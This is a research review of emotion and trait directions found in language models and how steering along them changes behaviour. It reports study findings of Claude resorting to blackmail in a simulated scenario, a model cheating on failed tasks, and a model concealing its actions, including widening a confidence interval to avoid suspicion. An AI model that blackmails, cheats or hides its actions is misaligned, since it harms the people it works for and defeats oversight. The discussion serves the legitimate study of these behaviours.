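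The stories were about fictional characters, but the directions also respond to other people's emotions. According to Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, the same direction is active whether Claude is processing a character's situation, a user's or its own. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant at the moment, not a lasting mood. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, adds that Claude has separate representations of the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, and that those for the present speaker overlap with the directions from the stories. Neither account mentions a direction used only for Claude's own emotions.

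Steering along these directions nevertheless changed what Claude did. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) describe a simulated corporate scenario in which Claude could resort to blackmail. Strengthening desperation and suppressing calm raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, while steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional people and produced through representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that Claude feels anything.

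Representing a concept could have this effect even if the model doesn't have the trait. If a model works out what an agent in a given position would do next, strengthening "desperate" makes desperate acts more likely, just as it would in a story. Zare concedes that steering can't rule this out, because models use such concepts to predict text. Steering also doesn't show that desperation caused the blackmail in the 22% of unsteered cases where it occurred. If desperation readings were higher before blackmail than in otherwise similar runs where Claude held back, that would be evidence for this.

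Hollowell's replication supports the concept reading. It used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant, and new stories written by Claude. The main axis among the emotions again ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and it correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. The correlation was already 0.48 in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the model processes any context, so much of the human-like arrangement seems to come from what the words mean. Hollowell did no steering, so the replication does not test the blackmail result.

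Goldenberg and Gross also think that Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts, not functional emotions. One of their arguments is that a human emotion produces varied patterns in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned meaning. This argument is weak, because averaging 1,200 stories gives a single vector however much the stories differ.

Their other argument is better. They point out that fear in people narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they want evidence of similar, sustained changes in how a model processes information, which they say Claude doesn't show. But what a model attends to depends on its activations, so researchers could check whether steering a model towards fear makes it attend more to threats.

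### Emotions or situations

Peiris suggests that the emotion directions may track situations rather than emotions, including how few options are left, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so directions computed from emotional stories would pick them up. Steering towards desperation might then work by making the model act like an agent that is running out of options.

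Peiris draws on Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of experiments, directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while those for negative emotions made them rarer. A direction for the trait "perfectionist" reduced these actions just as one for paranoia did, although perfectionism isn't an emotion. Both may have led the model to treat the situation as risky. In another set, the desperation reading rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it had found a way forward, even by cheating.

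Some of the evidence is weaker. Readings on the hope and satisfaction directions rose after the model settled on an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this anomalous if the directions track functional emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied when they wrongly think they have succeeded.

Peiris proposes a test on episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing, including one where it deliberately widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features for concealment and manipulation but did not report emotion readings, which the test would add. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the states that matter for safety lie outside the emotion directions. If the readings rise and fall with the features, the emotional interpretation remains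 tenable. Researchers could also measure sparse autoencoder features on the failed tasks, to see whether those related to cheating become active before the desperation direction does.

A flat reading would matter to anyone who monitors models through emotions, but it wouldn't refute the emotional account of the other episodes, because people can conceal things calmly. A test that varied emotion and situation separately would be more decisive. For example, one character could stay cheerful with only one option left, while another despairs with many.

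Trait directions need the same check. A sycophancy direction might track whether the user is hoping for praise, and would then be just as active when the model replies candidly. Comparing its activation on candid and flattering replies to the same hopeful user would reveal this.

### Directions that follow the current character

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran a test that nearly separates a concept from a character's attitude. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used its choices to score how strongly it favoured each task. They found the direction in its activations that best predicted these scores. Finally, they compared replies to 500 harmful tasks with replies to harmless versions on the same topics, first with Gemma as the Assistant and then with Gemma playing an evil character.

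| Source of the reading | Harmful minus harmless, Assistant | Harmful minus harmless, evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| A separate text-encoding model | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The text encoder processed the same conversations, including the instruction to be evil, but still rated the harmful tasks lower. A direction for the concept of harm shouldn't change sign under that instruction either, but Gemma's did, so it seems to track what the current character favours. It also predicted the evil character's choices among other tasks with a modest correlation of 0.24 (only about 6% of the variation), although those choices correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's.

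The direction also affected behaviour. Across six characters, steering towards one task and away from another raised the average chance of choosing the first from about 5% to 95%. In open-ended replies, the same steering made the evil character more evil but didn't measurably change how evil the Assistant was. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference underlying all the characters and found no clear evidence of one. A model's "own" tendency may therefore be no more than the tendency of the character it plays by default.

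Directions for other properties also depend on the role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They gave Gemma a scripted conversation in which an AI model comes to describe itself as a god. By the end, false answers about the topics of the conversation lay further towards the "true" end than correct ones, while answers to basic science questions hardly moved. This happened even though Gemma had not written the script. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the text clearly presented it as a story. This difference between taking part in a conversation and reading fiction is hard to explain if the direction responds only to content.

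A model that only represents a character could still acquire its traits after further training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which two types of character, such as helpful and dismissive, reacted differently to the same trigger. Characters that resembled the Assistant influenced it most. When a system prompt made the Assistant sarcastic, sarcastic characters had more influence.

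### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues surveyed which traits Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B show by default and which appear only under steering. GPT-oss also scored the replies from 0 to 100 for each trait. The researchers then steered with up to 2.5 times the trait vector, calculated the average gain and sorted the traits into three categories.

| Category | Score without steering | Gain from steering |
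|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 | At most 10 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10, or the method gave no usable signal |

The traits came from four domains: replies to people seeking therapy, general style and personality, teaching young children, and work as an AI agent.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen: natural / steerable / intractable | GPT-oss: natural / steerable / intractable |
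|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The generic counts for GPT-oss add up to 18 because the model produced no usable examples of one trait.

All nine agentic traits, including resourceful, curious and ethical, were natural in both models. But the questions described a situation, such as another agent having stopped work shortly before a deadline, and asked what the model would do. The scores therefore reflect the models' written answers about their conduct. Zhao and colleagues found that agents' self-reported traits had almost no relation to their habits on real tasks, so a model that describes a resourceful plan may not carry it out.

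A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. The same six traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, and the psychologist had marked all six as desirable. The seventh desirable trait, a preference for exploring problems through open questions, was not natural in either model, and the psychologist considered it desirable in moderation. The models' defaults therefore matched the psychologist's judgements on 16 of the 17 traits. The chance that six traits picked at random would all be desirable is about 1 in 1,800.

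Chance can't explain this match, but a halo effect might. The psychologist judged the traits, not the models' replies. If the judge model gave any competent reply high scores for every desirable trait, those traits would all appear natural. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the judge model can distinguish an empathetic reply from one that is only trustworthy.

### Traits that appear only under steering

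Qwen's largest gains were for hyperbole (42 points) and impoliteness (41 points). Zeng and colleagues call steerable traits latent, which could suggest that Qwen has a hidden tendency to be rude.

The "steerable" category is too broad to support this, because it can include a trait that the model already shows strongly, with an unsteered score of 69. The researchers also didn't compare their trait vectors with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model in general. The strongest steering, like Wu and Henriksson's, probably goes far beyond the natural range.

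Steering shows at most that Qwen can write rude replies when pushed to, just as a polite actor can deliver rude lines from a script. Evidence of a latent tendency would be rudeness that appears without anyone inducing it, for example late in a frustrating conversation or after further training on something unrelated to manners.

The four views disagree about what a latent trait would be:

- If behaviour and direction measure one attribute, a low score means a low level of rudeness. Steering raises the level but reveals nothing about what it was before. Polite replies with a high unsteered projection would mean that at least one of the measures is wrong.
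- If the trait is the behaviour, Qwen is rude only if it would be rude in suitable ordinary circumstances, and having a vector added to its activations isn't one of them. A smith can make steel brittle by hardening it, but that doesn't make it brittle beforehand.
- If the trait is the internal state, a polite model could be rude, provided that the state is active and something blocks its expression. A direction that researchers could activate isn't enough. The survey can't identify such cases, because its categories depend on judge ratings and not on unsteered projections.
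- For a pluralist, the answer depends on the kind of rudeness and on the character. A trait could be latent in the Assistant and obvious in another character that the same model plays.

A model may be able to represent a trait even if that trait is intractable. For example, a model has to recognise malice in order to refuse to play a malicious character.

### Durability and character

Even a state that causes behaviour may be too fleeting to count as a trait. Zare argues that functional emotions fall short of character, which is a stable and integrated organisation of emotional dispositions. Zare thinks that character has three requirements:

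- *Stakes*: something has to matter for the system's continued operation. A model can ignore a sentence about a low battery, but a robot can't ignore an empty one.
- *Continuity*: past episodes have to change how the system responds, which takes more than storing them in a log for later retrieval.
- *A self-model*: the system needs a lasting sense of which history and values are its own.

These requirements are too strict for most of the traits researchers study in models. A model can have a habit of praising bad essays, for example, without having stakes or memories. Zare also acknowledges that the argument doesn't show that all three are necessary. But a trait lasts by definition, so it requires some durability.

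Zare uses Aristotle's distinction between virtuous people and merely self-controlled ones. Both do the right thing, but self-controlled people have to overcome a desire to do otherwise. The two blunt models described earlier differ in the same way, because only one of them suppresses a tendency to flatter.

Zare proposes telling such cases apart by disturbing a system for some time, then stopping and observing whether it recovers. A single brief disturbance isn't informative, because its effects fade in any system. To test candour, researchers could steer a model towards flattery for ten turns, stop, and ask for feedback on new essays while the flattering replies remain in the conversation. They would do the same with a second model that was equally candid at the start only because it was instructed to be, without repeating the instruction. If only the uninstructed model becomes candid again,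 the two had different dispositions. If both recover equally well, the test has failed to distinguish them. Recovery doesn't show that a disposition is good, since flattery can be durable too.

Zeng and colleagues have some indirect evidence on durability. They steered Qwen towards two generic traits at once, testing all 171 possible pairs. Both traits fell well below their usual steered levels in 40 of the 120 pairs of steerable traits, but in none of the 51 pairs that included a natural trait. Natural traits may therefore be harder to dislodge. However, Qwen had only three natural traits in this domain, and the steering was reinforcing them too.
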